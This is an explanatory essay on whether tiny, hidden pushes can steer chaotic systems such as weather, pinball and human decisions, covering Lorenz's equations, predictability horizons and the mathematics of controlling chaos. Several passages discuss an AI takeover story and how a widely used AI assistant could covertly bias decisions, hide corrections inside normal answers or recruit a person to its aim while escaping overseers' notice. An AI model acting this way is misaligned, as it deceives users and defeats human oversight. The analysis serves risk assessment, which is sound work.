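# Can small, undetectable interventions reliably steer chaotic physical and social systems?

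## What the claim says and the ideas it depends on

A system is chaotic, or sensitively dependent on initial conditions, if it follows fixed rules but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's normal range. Weather is the standard example. Two atmospheres that differ today by less than any instrument can measure will have different storms some weeks from now. Scientists have mostly treated this as a limit on forecasting, but it also suggests that someone who knew where and when to intervene might produce a large effect with an intervention too small for anyone to notice.

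Some meteorologists take the possibility seriously as a research aim. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, propose using chaos to steer the weather with a series of tiny interventions, for instance shifting a region of extreme rain to avoid a disaster. The same idea appears in writing on AI risk as a story about takeover, retold in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In the story, a confined AI says something to its keeper, the keeper uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and a chain of events that no human could follow ends in factories with the power to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the argument ridiculous because some link in the chain will be chaotic and no intelligence could predict past it. The group adds that few people base their worries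 about AI on this story.

The strong form of the claim is that a hidden actor can bring about outcomes of its choice nearly every time. The weak form is that it can shift their odds. A push is a deliberate small change to a system's state or settings (a "perturbation" in the technical literature). Steering means raising the probability of an outcome chosen in advance, and it is reliable if that outcome follows nearly every time. Someone who loads a coin to land heads 51% of the time has steered it, but not reliably.

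Whether the strong claim or only the weak one is true matters a good deal for a widely used AI system. Such a system may answer questions and rank news for millions of people, help to run power grids or delivery networks, and advise individuals on what to buy or whom to hire. This gives it many opportunities to intervene and much data on the people and machines it would influence. If the strong claim is true, overseers could check every answer, find each one harmless, and still lose control of where events are heading. If only the weak claim is true, the concern is small biases that add up, which auditors with enough data have some chance of finding. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that an AI can manipulate a person more easily if it can predict their response to anything it shows them, so chaos in human behaviour would make precise, long-term control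 harder.

### Lorenz's weather equations

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came upon chaos by accident. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account. To repeat part of a weather simulation, he typed in figures from an earlier printout, which showed only three decimal places. The new run matched the old one at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days until, in the second month, the two runs no longer resembled each other.

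That simulation had twelve variables. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in three, which describe a layer of fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = −XZ + rX − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the intensity of the convection, the rolling motion in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. The sign of X gives the direction of the roll. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents. Z measures how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. The constant σ depends on the fluid, b on the shape of the rolls, and r on the strength of the heating. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28.

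These equations are deterministic, so the same starting values always give the same future. Yet after an initial surge, the simulated fluid rolled in one direction, with slowly growing oscillations, until about the 1,650th step of the computation, and then began reversing at irregular intervals. Plotted in X, Y and Z, its path loops around one centre, crosses to loop around another, and crosses back, forming a shape like a butterfly's two wings. Lorenz showed that when a system of this kind stays within bounds and never settles into repetition, its path is for practical purposes unstable: two states too close to tell apart can lead to considerably different ones. He did not know whether this instability would defeat a forecast of the real atmosphere in "a few days or a few centuries".

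No comparable set of equations to these three exists for people, and the evidence for chaos is patchier. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds some of the clearest signs of chaos in traffic flow but questions the evidence from financial markets. It concludes that both chaotic and orderly behaviour seem possible at every scale from nerve cells to societies.

### How far ahead a forecast reaches

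The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate, and a positive value is the usual mark of chaos. An error that starts small grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time. For Lorenz's equations with his constants λ is about 0.9 per unit of the model's time, so an error doubles roughly once in each loop around a wing. From this rate follows the predictability horizon T, the time after which an initial error has grown too large for a forecast to be of use. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics, give it as

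T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

where the tolerance is the largest error the forecaster can accept.

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and the forecaster starts with an error one thousandth of the tolerance. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. With instruments a thousand times better, the starting error is a millionth of the tolerance, and the forecast lasts about twenty doublings, or 40 days. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns, and argue from them that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. Others, including someone who replied to the essay *You can't predict a game of pinball*, doubt that a limit on prediction sets a limit on skill.

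The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, but in the atmosphere smaller-scale errors grow faster. Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, put the doubling time at about three days for errors in the broad weather pattern and at hours or less for errors in the position of single clouds. Errors in the clouds then spread to the broad pattern. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows how this could limit forecasts. If a weather model gives good forecasts for seven days, and each halving of the smallest scale it resolves brings in errors that grow twice as fast as those before, the first halving adds 3.5 days, the next 1.75, and so on, and the total never passes 14. The forecast horizon would then stay finite however small the initial error, which is a much stricter limit than the formula gives. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid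 motion behave this way, but physics-based simulations point in that direction. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe tiny disturbances that grow first in areas of convection and affect even the largest, planetary scales after about two weeks.

Two weeks is an average, and Palmer stresses that the horizon varies with the starting state. On some days the atmosphere is easy to forecast, and on others small differences soon lead to very different weather. The two-week figure is also contested. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, an AI weather model, for dates throughout 2020 until its forecasts best matched the weather that followed. With those starting states, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. This shows that such starting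 states exist for GraphCast, but the method can't find them in advance because it uses the later weather as input.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models forecast well but lack the fast growth of very small errors seen in physics-based simulations. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. When they ran the version of one such model, Pangu-Weather, that advances an hour at a time instead of a day, something like the missing growth appeared, and the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. The model that best predicts next week's weather may therefore be a poor guide to how a very small push would change it.

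### Changing an outcome and steering it

Lorenz asked in the title of his talk whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He began by playing down the idea. If one flap can do this, he said, so can every other flap and the activities of countless stronger creatures, including humans. And if a flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that over the years such disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events.

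So the butterfly changes the outcome without steering it. To steer, an actor has to know which push leads to the outcome it wants, which requires forecasting the effect of each. When Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep a simulation of Lorenz's 1963 system in one wing of its attractor, pushes in random directions were ineffective, but pushes of the same small size computed from forecasts worked.

Such forecasts suffer from both state uncertainty, which is the steerer's error about the system's present condition, and model error, which is a fault in the steerer's rules for how the system evolves. Better measurement of the present reduces only state uncertainty. Boffetta and colleagues show how model error comes to act like state uncertainty, using a forecast of Lorenz's equations that starts from a perfect state but has a slightly wrong value of the constant r. The wrong value soon produces a small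 error in the forecast state, which then grows at the usual exponential rate, as though it had been a measurement error of about that size from the start. In the worked example above, a model error equivalent to a measurement error of a thousandth of the tolerance would limit the forecast to about 20 days, however good the instruments became.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart. When Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from GraphCast's improved starting states, the errors fell by at most 21 percent, compared with 86 percent at ten days in GraphCast. Part of the apparent improvement in the starting states was therefore compensation for GraphCast's own faults rather than a more accurate description of the atmosphere.

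How much forecasting a steerer needs also depends on whether it can act again. In open-loop control, the steerer chooses the push in advance and doesn't intervene again. The story of the keeper's tone of voice is an example, because everything has to go to plan after a single remark. In feedback control, the steerer repeatedly measures the result and corrects it, so an error in the forecast has only a limited time to grow. AI Impacts gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system this way. The steerer must be able to put in signals of the same sort as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and it must do so faster than the Lyapunov time, 1/λ. For weather, the group expects daily adjustment. Well-developed methods exist for choosing the corrections, but all of them require the steerer to stay in contact with the system, which gives an observer more chances to notice.

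### What "undetectable" can mean

An intervention may escape notice because noise hides it. In Miyoshi and Sun's simulations, the pushes could be as small as about 3 percent of the typical observation error, so nobody relying on those observations would have seen any single push. But anyone familiar with the simulated system would have noticed their effect. The controlled system stayed in one wing for 8,000 steps, or more than 100 loops, whereas without control it changes wings after a little over two loops on average.

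Normal variation can also hide the effect. Tornadoes are common in Texas in spring, and if small disturbances only change the order of weather events, as Lorenz proposed, then counting tornadoes will not reveal that somebody deliberately caused one of them. An actor who wants a single plausible outcome can hide this way, but hiding gets harder when the actor wants the same outcome repeatedly.

The intervention and the outcome may also both be visible while nobody can show that one caused the other. If an aircraft seeds clouds and a flood follows, it remains unclear whether the seeding caused the flood, because nobody can observe what the same atmosphere would have done without it. When an intervention reaches many separate people, investigators can measure its effect by comparing them with a randomized holdout, a randomly chosen group that does not receive the intervention. For a single storm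 or election, they have to rely on a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. Lorenz recognized that a weather forecast can serve as this baseline only while the forecast is still good, so it fails beyond the forecast horizon, where the effects of a very small push would show up.

Detectability therefore always depends on the observer. It is how well someone with given data can tell that an intervention is taking place, at a stated rate of false alarms. The definition has to include this rate because an alarm that went off every day would catch every intervention. We can then calculate how many cases the observer needs.

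### Two routes

A steerer might rely on a single timed push, one small intervention at a moment of high sensitivity. The keeper's tone of voice is an example, and so would be a flap of wings on a day when the atmosphere could easily develop in either of two ways. The steerer has to forecast the right moment, the direction of the push and its consequences up to the point where the outcome is settled. Feedback control of a chaotic system uses a series of such pushes, each calculated anew.

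The other route is to apply a small bias in the same direction to very many separate decisions. Suppose an AI assistant advises on a million yes-or-no choices that would otherwise split evenly, and its wording raises the chance of a yes from 50 to 51 percent. That adds about 10,000 yeses, whereas chance alone would typically move the total by about 500 if people decide independently. So even if only the weak claim holds for each decision, the actor can reliably steer the total.

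The bias doesn't require a long forecast or chaos, but it must work in the intended direction and keep working as people and institutions react. The 10,000 extra yeses may also be only a means to something else, such as a change of government or a fall in a share price. The steerer would then have to predict whether they would bring that about, and may know no more about it than anyone else.

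## Arguments from first principles about intelligence and chaos

Chaos limits what anyone can predict. People have tried to settle by argument alone the separate question of whether it also limits what an intelligent agent can do. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts makes the most detailed case for such a limit in the 2023 essay *You can't predict a game of pinball*. Heninger claims that no intelligence, however great, could keep a pinball bouncing among three disks for more than 12 bounces.

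### The pinball calculation

The simplified game has three round disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the gap between any two is L = 5 cm. The ball loses no energy when it bounces, so it moves at constant speed. The player launches it once and tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It strikes at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and its direction changes by 2θ. A second launch, parallel to the first but shifted sideways by a tiny distance db, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The two paths therefore leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other, and by the next disk they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

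new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error = 5 × old error

Twelve bounces multiply the error by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. In Heninger's example, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one path strikes the centre of a disk, the other misses it.

The arithmetic is right, but the figure of 12 depends on simplifications. Heninger ignores that after the first bounce, the two paths are already diverging when they reach a disk. For a ball going straight back and forth between two disks, accounting for this divergence raises the factor from 5 to about 6.9, and the atom-sized error reaches 2 cm after 10 bounces. Heninger also treats the ball as a point. A ball 2 cm across would travel less far between collisions, which lowers the factor to about 3.7 and moves the limit to about 15 bounces.

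The assumed starting error is more doubtful. Heninger argues that nobody can position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The more exactly we fix an object's position, the less certain its velocity becomes. For a pinball, though, this matters only at far smaller distances. With an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle would allow a starting error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and so about 22 predictable bounces if the error grows fivefold at each one. The roughness and thermal motion of the atoms in the ball and disks are a better reason to set the limit near 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Either way, the number of predictable bounces is limited, because a ten-million-fold improvement in precision adds only ten. A player who can aim to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball by the fourth bounce.

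### From the ball to a general limit on skill

Heninger concludes that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that does consistently well. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess, machines have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns, so greater intelligence helps little with planning. An AI would have to win by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table.

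Heninger and Aysja Johnson extend the argument to people. They estimate that where nerve cells behave chaotically, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. Even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would then soon stop matching the chaotic activity of the original. This would prevent an AI from manipulating someone by testing many remarks on a simulated copy of the person and using the one that worked best.

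They accept that much human behaviour is still predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic or the behaviour may depend on averages that stay steady. This is a large concession, because someone who wants to sell a product or win a vote doesn't need to know which nerve cells will fire. They also mention an obvious test but had not carried it out, which is to look at how much the most skilled human brainwashers have achieved.

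Knowing that a system is chaotic can still be useful. *Applications of Chaos* (2024), a blog post written with Hastings Greer, points out that this knowledge rules out many solutions and tools, which saves engineers time and money and gives them something to tell their managers. A critic of Heninger's essay replies that people use chaos this way to intimidate others out of looking for a solution. AI Impacts partly agrees. It says that one has to check whether somebody could remove or control the chaos before calling a system truly unpredictable, and that not every chaotic system will pass this test.

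### Control in place of foresight

The same critic accepts the pinball mathematics but rejects the conclusion about skill. Skill consists of acting after the launch, which nobody in Heninger's game can do. Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion if the limit had been 120 bounces, which suggests that the number does little to support the conclusion.

The critic argues that prediction and control are parts of one problem, and that an agent that can act needs less foresight. Fast control can make up for poor prediction and weak interventions, and better prediction or stronger interventions can make up for slow control. The hot plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor, would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but simple, fast control systems can hold it. An upside-down pendulum will stay upright if its pivot vibrates quickly enough, even though nothing measures or predicts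 its motion.

The critic adds that a system that is very sensitive where its path crosses from one region to another must be insensitive elsewhere, so a controller can concentrate on keeping it away from the crossings. This describes some systems well, including Lorenz's equations, whose solutions move between two wings, but not all. Heninger's game is a counterexample, because every bounce multiplies the error at least fivefold.

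Critics also appeal to the mathematician John von Neumann, whom one of them quotes as saying that what we cannot predict, we shall control. The usual wording is "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Perturbation Quotes* traces it to the physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions*. The words are Dyson's description of a talk about weather that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950, not a direct quotation. As Dyson recalled it, von Neumann hoped to send out aircraft with smoke generators to warm or cool the air at chosen places.

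Dyson told the story to disagree with von Neumann. According to *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, he argued in his 1985 Gifford Lectures that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, because a small disturbance only turns it into another chaotic motion. This was too pessimistic. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small, repeatedly adjusted changes to a system's settings can turn chaotic motion into a regular cycle. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported an experiment that used chaos's sensitivity to small changes to bring a system quickly to a state chosen in advance. So von Neumann was right that some unstable systems are controllable, but a second-hand remark about his hope of controlling the weather doesn't show that all unstable systems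 are.

### How much foresight an agent needs

The critic cites an economic model, published in final form in 2021, for the claim that control reduces the need for foresight. *Prediction*, the 2018 draft by Millner and Heyen, considers a decision-maker who sets some level X in every period, such as a firm's output. She loses more the further X is from the best level for the conditions that actually arise. Changing X costs her ½α(change in X)², where α sets how expensive adjustment is, so one big change costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. In each period she also receives new forecasts of all future periods.

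Millner and Heyen then suppose she has a fixed amount of forecast precision to divide between the near and distant future. In their main examples, she puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead. Even when adjustment is very expensive, she puts very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead. If a long-range forecast is wrong, a short-range one will reveal the mistake while she can still do something about it.

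Someone who gets only one chance, such as an actor relying on a single timed push, can't change course afterward. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary by the American Economic Association, gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops when the weather turns bad a couple of months after planting.

The model also leaves out steering, because the decision-maker can't influence the conditions she faces. Millner and Heyen say their results apply less well to large entities whose actions affect the uncertainties around them. The paper therefore supports the critic's point about agents that adapt to a changing world, but it doesn't show that an agent with short-range forecasts can choose how the world changes.

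### What expert pinball players do

Both sides use expert pinball players as evidence. Heninger writes that these players mostly avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and sends it back to them. Critics reply that the best players can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired, so chaos doesn't keep their scores low.

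Catching the ball works because it removes the accumulated error. A ball resting on a flipper is in a known place, however it got there, so the player then needs to predict only one shot. This refutes Heninger's statement that nobody can do consistently well without predicting what will happen, at least if the statement means predicting far ahead.

But the experts don't show that anyone can choose the ball's path through the chaotic region. Their method wouldn't help a player who had to launch the ball once and make it hit a particular disk on the twentieth bounce. It also isn't an example of small pushes having large effects, because a flipper hits the ball hard enough to throw it up the table.

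In a later essay, another writer concludes more broadly from such cases that chaos limits a superintelligent AI without preventing it from outwitting humanity and taking over. The writer argues that if chaos were common enough to make planning useless for such an AI, it would make planning useless for humans too, but humans plan successfully by finding the parts of the world that are regular. The writer sees no good reason to think we have already found most of them. This is a reasonable objection to a general ceiling on intelligence, but it doesn't support the story of the keeper's tone of voice, because exploiting regularities is quite different from setting off a long chaotic chain. Heninger and Johnson don't think chaos makes us safe either. They doubt that people aided by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligent one.

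### An actor that has to stay hidden

Commenters on the AI Impacts essays also disagreed about control of chaotic systems. One argued that chaotic systems are steerable, since anyone who knows their rules and present state can direct them with arbitrarily weak influence. Others answered that steering a system requires knowing its state well enough to predict it, and that control lasts only as long as the controller keeps intervening. One commenter suggested that if human minds work like this, a retreat in the countryside would free someone from an AI's influence. That seems too hopeful where the influence has left a stable habit or belief, which can last without further intervention.

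Heninger's argument is therefore strongest against the plan that would be easiest to hide, in which the actor intervenes once and withdraws. Repeated correction is more likely to work, but how easily observers notice it depends on the system. Anyone watching a pinball player can see the flippers move, and von Neumann's aircraft would have been easy to notice. A widely used AI assistant could hide its corrections more easily, because people come back to it every day and tell it how things are going. It could observe and correct during its ordinary work, provided that every correction also passed as a normal answer, although its overseers might keep a record of all those answers.

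In Millner and Heyen's model, higher adjustment costs make long-range forecasts more valuable. The risk of exposure acts like an adjustment cost, but chaos makes long-range forecasts hard to obtain. If only large corrections attract attention, a hidden actor can still make many small ones with little risk. But if every contact carries the same risk, splitting a correction into smaller parts increases the total risk.

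Avoiding the chaos is another option, though it may also leave traces. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner has a reason to make its surroundings less chaotic, and notes that planned forests and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. The critic's alternatives include using magnets on the ball, opening the machine and faking the score. To limit hurricane damage, the critic proposes quietly changing tax and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people live on the coast. None of these methods relies on a small push growing into a large effect, and those that might go unnoticed would do so only through ordinary secrecy or because nobody was paying attention.

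One commenter pointed out that other people can also cancel the hidden actor's influence, with much less intelligence, if they correct their own course more often than it does. They can also base decisions on random numbers that it can't affect. The commenter allowed two exceptions, in which the intervention reliably disables the people who would respond to it or creates something able to correct itself. For example, an AI might persuade one person to adopt its aim and then leave that person to pursue it. The first conversation could be brief and private, but the recruit would have to keep acting where others might notice.

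### Push size, measurement and timing

The size of the pushes, the precision of the measurements, and the frequency of corrections an actor needs all depend on one another, as Heninger's game shows. Suppose a hidden player wants to move the ball's path by 1 cm at a later disk, and assume the factor of 5 is exact. This takes a sideways push of 2 mm one bounce ahead, 0.08 mm three bounces ahead, and less than a thousandth of a millimetre six bounces ahead. But the player must know the ball's position more precisely than the size of the push, or the push is as likely to spoil the shot as to make it. An earlier push is therefore easier to hide but harder to aim. The player can work with cruder measurements by acting later or more often, but this requires larger pushes or more of them.

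Argument alone can't establish how quickly errors grow in a storm or an election, which variables the actor can observe and change, or how soon other people respond. We would have to measure these. One commenter held that, with some finite precision of measurement and modelling, anyone with even a slight influence on a system could largely control it as far ahead as they liked. But if the atmosphere behaves as Palmer describes, no measurement of its present state, however precise, would extend the forecast beyond a fixed time. Anyone steering it would then have to measure again and make corrections before that time ran out.

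## The mathematics of steering chaos by feedback

The 1990 method of Ott and colleagues, which showed that Dyson was too pessimistic about controlling chaos, uses periodic orbits that the chaotic system already contains. These are paths that repeat exactly after one or more steps, and a chaotic system typically has infinitely many of them. They are all unstable, so a system exactly on one would stay there, but even the smallest deviation grows until the system has left. Given enough time, a chaotic system comes close to every state in its range, so it repeatedly passes near each of these orbits. A controller can wait until the system is near one and then cancel each deviation while it is still small.

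### From recordings to corrections

The controller doesn't need the system's equations. It first records one measurable quantity, such as a voltage, and searches the record for stretches in which the system almost repeats itself. These stretches show where the periodic orbits lie and how quickly the system moves away from them. The operator picks the orbit that gives the best performance. The controller then slightly changes a parameter, which is an adjustable setting of the system, and measures how far the orbit shifts. These measurements give a rule for converting any small deviation from the orbit into a correction.

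From then on, the controller leaves the system alone until the state is close enough to the orbit for the correction needed to be within a preset limit. It applies the correction for one step, measures the state again and calculates a new correction. If the system escapes, the controller returns the parameter to its normal value and waits for the state to come near the orbit again. In most systems, part of the deviation shrinks by itself, so the correction only has to remove the part that grows.

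### The logistic map

Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with the logistic map, a formula that produces each value of x from the one before:

x′ = r x (1 − x)

Here x lies between 0 and 1, and r is the parameter. They use r = 3.8, but the map is also chaotic at r = 3.9, the value used below.

The simplest periodic orbit is a fixed point, a value of x that reproduces itself. Setting x′ = x gives x* = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744. The slope of the map there is r(1 − 2x*) = 2 − r = −1.9, so a small deviation switches sides and nearly doubles at every step. Changing r by a small amount δr moves the next value of x by x*(1 − x*)δr, or about 0.19 δr. To land on the fixed point, the controller makes the two effects cancel:

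−1.9 (x − x*) + 0.19 δr = 0, so δr ≈ 10 (x − x*)

Suppose x = 0.747, which is 0.0034 above the fixed point. The controller raises r by 0.034 for one step, and the next value is 0.7435, 0.0001 from the fixed point. A second correction to r, of about 0.001, brings the deviation below a millionth. Without control, x would have gone to 0.737, 0.756 and 0.720, and reached 0.41 by the seventh step.

If r may change by at most 0.05, the rule works only when x is within about 0.005 of the fixed point. Otherwise, the controller has to wait for x to enter this window. If x spent equal time in every part of its range, about 0.10 to 0.98, it would enter the window about once every 90 steps. Halving the permitted change in r halves the window and doubles the average wait.

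Using smaller pushes lengthens the wait more in systems with more variables. Ott and colleagues tested their method on the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example, from 128 random starting states. Their formula implies that making the largest permitted push ten times smaller makes the average wait about 15 times longer.

The controller can also move the system to a different orbit. If it stops correcting for the current orbit, the system drifts away, and the controller can hold it near another orbit when it passes close to one. Ott and colleagues therefore regard chaos as a possible advantage. Small changes to a parameter can select among many different motions in a chaotic system, but they only slightly alter a stable cycle.

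These methods work only while the controller keeps acting on the system. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map at r = 3.7825, switching control on at step 50 and off at step 150. The system settled near its fixed point while control was on and became unstable again as soon as control stopped. As in Miyoshi and Sun's simulations, an observer could have seen the effect even if the pushes were too small to notice.

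### Noise and imperfect sensors

Real systems also undergo random disturbances, which the controller can correct only after they happen. If no disturbance moves x by more than the half-width of the window (0.005 in the example), the controller can always recover at the next step. A larger disturbance can push x out of the window, and the controller must then wait for x to return.

Noise often has no strict maximum, so how often control fails depends heavily on the noise's typical size. Suppose each step adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. A kick larger than 0.005 then occurs about once in two million steps. With a standard deviation of 0.0025, it occurs about once in 22 steps. The system takes roughly 90 steps to return, so it would then be under control only about a fifth of the time. When Ott and colleagues added noise to the Hénon map, the system stayed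 near its fixed point except for occasional bursts of chaos, which were rarer when the noise was weaker.

Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the controller's reading of x is wrong by 0.001, its correction to r is wrong by about 0.01, and the next value of x misses the fixed point by 0.0019. Touchette and Lloyd derive a general limit for a sensor that rounds its readings to intervals of a certain width. The controller can't hold the system within a band narrower than e^λ times that width, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. At r = 3.929, λ is 0.549 and this factor is 1.73.

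They simulated about 10,000 trajectories for each of four values of r. With the rounding sensor, the bands were only slightly wider than the limit, so the method of Ott and colleagues uses such readings nearly as well as possible. With random sensor errors, the result was clearly worse than the corresponding limit. A controller that responds in proportion to its reading responds to a large sensor error as it would to a large deviation.

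### Targeting

Waiting 90 steps may be acceptable, but in some systems the wait is too long for the method to be useful. In their 1992 experiment, Shinbrot and colleagues avoided the wait with a technique called targeting. A small push, chosen in advance, grows naturally and carries the system to the desired region.

For example, suppose the logistic map has r = 3.9 and starts at x = 0.4. Without intervention, the next three values are 0.936, 0.234 and 0.698, and the last is well outside the control window. But a controller can work backwards from the fixed point, 0.7436. The value 0.2564 leads to it in one step, and 0.9292 leads to 0.2564. To reach 0.9292 from 0.4, the controller lowers r by 0.028 for one step. The system then goes through 0.9292 and 0.2564 to the fixed point, where the method of Ott and colleagues can hold it.

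Macau and Grebogi (2008), in the handbook chapter *Controlling Chaos*, describe a procedure for finding such routes in systems with more variables. The procedure starts with a short line of states that small pushes can reach and calculates how each would evolve. It also traces the target region backward in time. Both the line and the region stretch exponentially, and because a chaotic system mixes its whole range, they eventually cross. The crossing point determines a route from start to target and the push required. If the route passes near the same state twice, the controller can use another small push to skip the loop in between.

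Because distances stretch exponentially, the travel time with targeting grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. If distances stretch by a factor of 1.9 at each step, making the target a thousand times smaller adds about 11 steps. Without targeting, the same change would make the wait for a chance visit about a thousand times longer in a system with one variable. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) reports a simulated case in which the system would typically take 10¹⁰ time units to reach the target region without targeting and about 10 with it.

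Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended the technique to a four-variable model of a mechanical system with two positive Lyapunov exponents, so errors grow in two independent directions. In one such model, of two connected rods kicked at regular intervals, reaching the target can take as few as 12 steps on average with targeting, compared with 10,000 or more without it.

In *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations*, Yang (2010) proves a general theorem that, under certain conditions, arbitrarily small pushes can take a system from any state near its chaotic set to any other. The chaotic set consists of the states among which the uncontrolled system wanders. The main condition is that the available pushes, combined with the system's own motion, can shift the state in every direction. The controller needs to act only while the system is in small regions around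 a finite number of periodic orbits.

This theorem is the closest mathematics comes to the strong claim, but it establishes only that a suitable series of pushes exists. It sets no limit on how long the steering takes, and it assumes that the controller knows both the rules and the state exactly. Even in the three-step example, an error of 0.001 in the first reading of x would move the final value by about 0.005, to the edge of the control window, so a practical controller measures again along the way.

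Targeting is easier to hide than holding a system still. The steered path through 0.9292 and 0.2564 looks like any other chaotic motion, and the controller could stop intervening afterward. An observer would notice the push only by knowing the map and seeing that the first step ended at 0.929 instead of 0.936. If natural noise were often that large, the observer couldn't tell a single push from noise, but the noise would also make the controller's aim unreliable.

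### How much information a controller needs

The more unstable a system is, the more a controller must learn about it. Touchette and Lloyd prove that each bit of information a controller gathers (the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question) can reduce its uncertainty about the system's final state by at most one bit beyond what the best open-loop control could achieve. An unstable system produces new uncertainty at every step, so the controller must keep gathering information.

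The data-rate theorem gives the minimum. To keep an unstable linear system from running away, the controller must receive information at a rate R, in bits per step, that satisfies

R > log₂|a₁| + log₂|a₂| + …

where each a is the factor by which a small deviation grows per step in one of the unstable directions. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Tatikonda and Mitter were among those who proved general versions, and Nair and Evans among those who extended the result to noisy systems. Near a fixed point, a nonlinear system behaves almost like a linear one, so the same formula gives the minimum for holding it there.

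For the logistic map at r = 3.9, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.9 per step. Since log₂ 1.9 is about 0.93 bits, one yes-or-no message per step is just enough. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in a narrow interval. A message identifying which half contains x halves the interval, and the next step stretches it by 1.9, to 95 percent of its original width, so the uncertainty slowly shrinks. If the growth factor were 2.1, the interval would end each step at 105 percent, and the controller would eventually lose control of the system. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* proves that this holds in general for one unstable direction, even with random disturbances: the number of distinct messages available at each step must exceed the growth factor.

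A controller working so close to the minimum tolerates little noise. If random disturbances widen the interval by a fixed amount at each step, its width settles at 20 times that amount with one-bit messages, but at only about twice that amount with two-bit messages, which identify the correct quarter of the interval. In the logistic example, where the control window is 0.01 wide, the one-bit controller could tolerate only about a tenth as much noise as the two-bit controller.

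These data rates are surprisingly low. In a system whose errors double every two days, the controller needs only half a bit per day for each unstable direction. But only information about those directions counts toward this minimum. The theorem also doesn't cover how easily the controller can obtain the information or whether its pushes can produce the required correction. For nonlinear systems, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* adds that holding a system at a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it under control from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, and the simple formula settles only the first.

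### What delay does

A measurement also becomes less useful as it ages. Suppose the controller can read x to within 0.001. If it acts immediately, the next value will be within 0.0019 of the fixed point. If the reading is one step old, the controller must first predict the present value, and the possible error rises to 0.0036. With a two-step delay it reaches 0.0069, which exceeds the 0.005 limit, so the controller can no longer be sure of holding the system.

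Ignoring the delay is worse. If the controller treats a reading from the previous step as current, the next deviation equals −1.9 times the present one plus 1.9 times the previous one. The deviation then grows about 2.6-fold per step, faster than with no control.

Event-triggered control can offset some of the delay. The sensor transmits only when a specific event occurs, such as the deviation crossing a threshold, so the timing of a message carries information in addition to its content. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016) shows that if the delay is short enough, the timing carries so much information that any data rate above zero is sufficient. Beyond a critical delay, the required rate begins to rise. It reaches the minimum given by the data-rate theorem when the delay equals the time the system takes to generate one bit of uncertainty. With a single unstable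 direction, this is the time an error takes to double.

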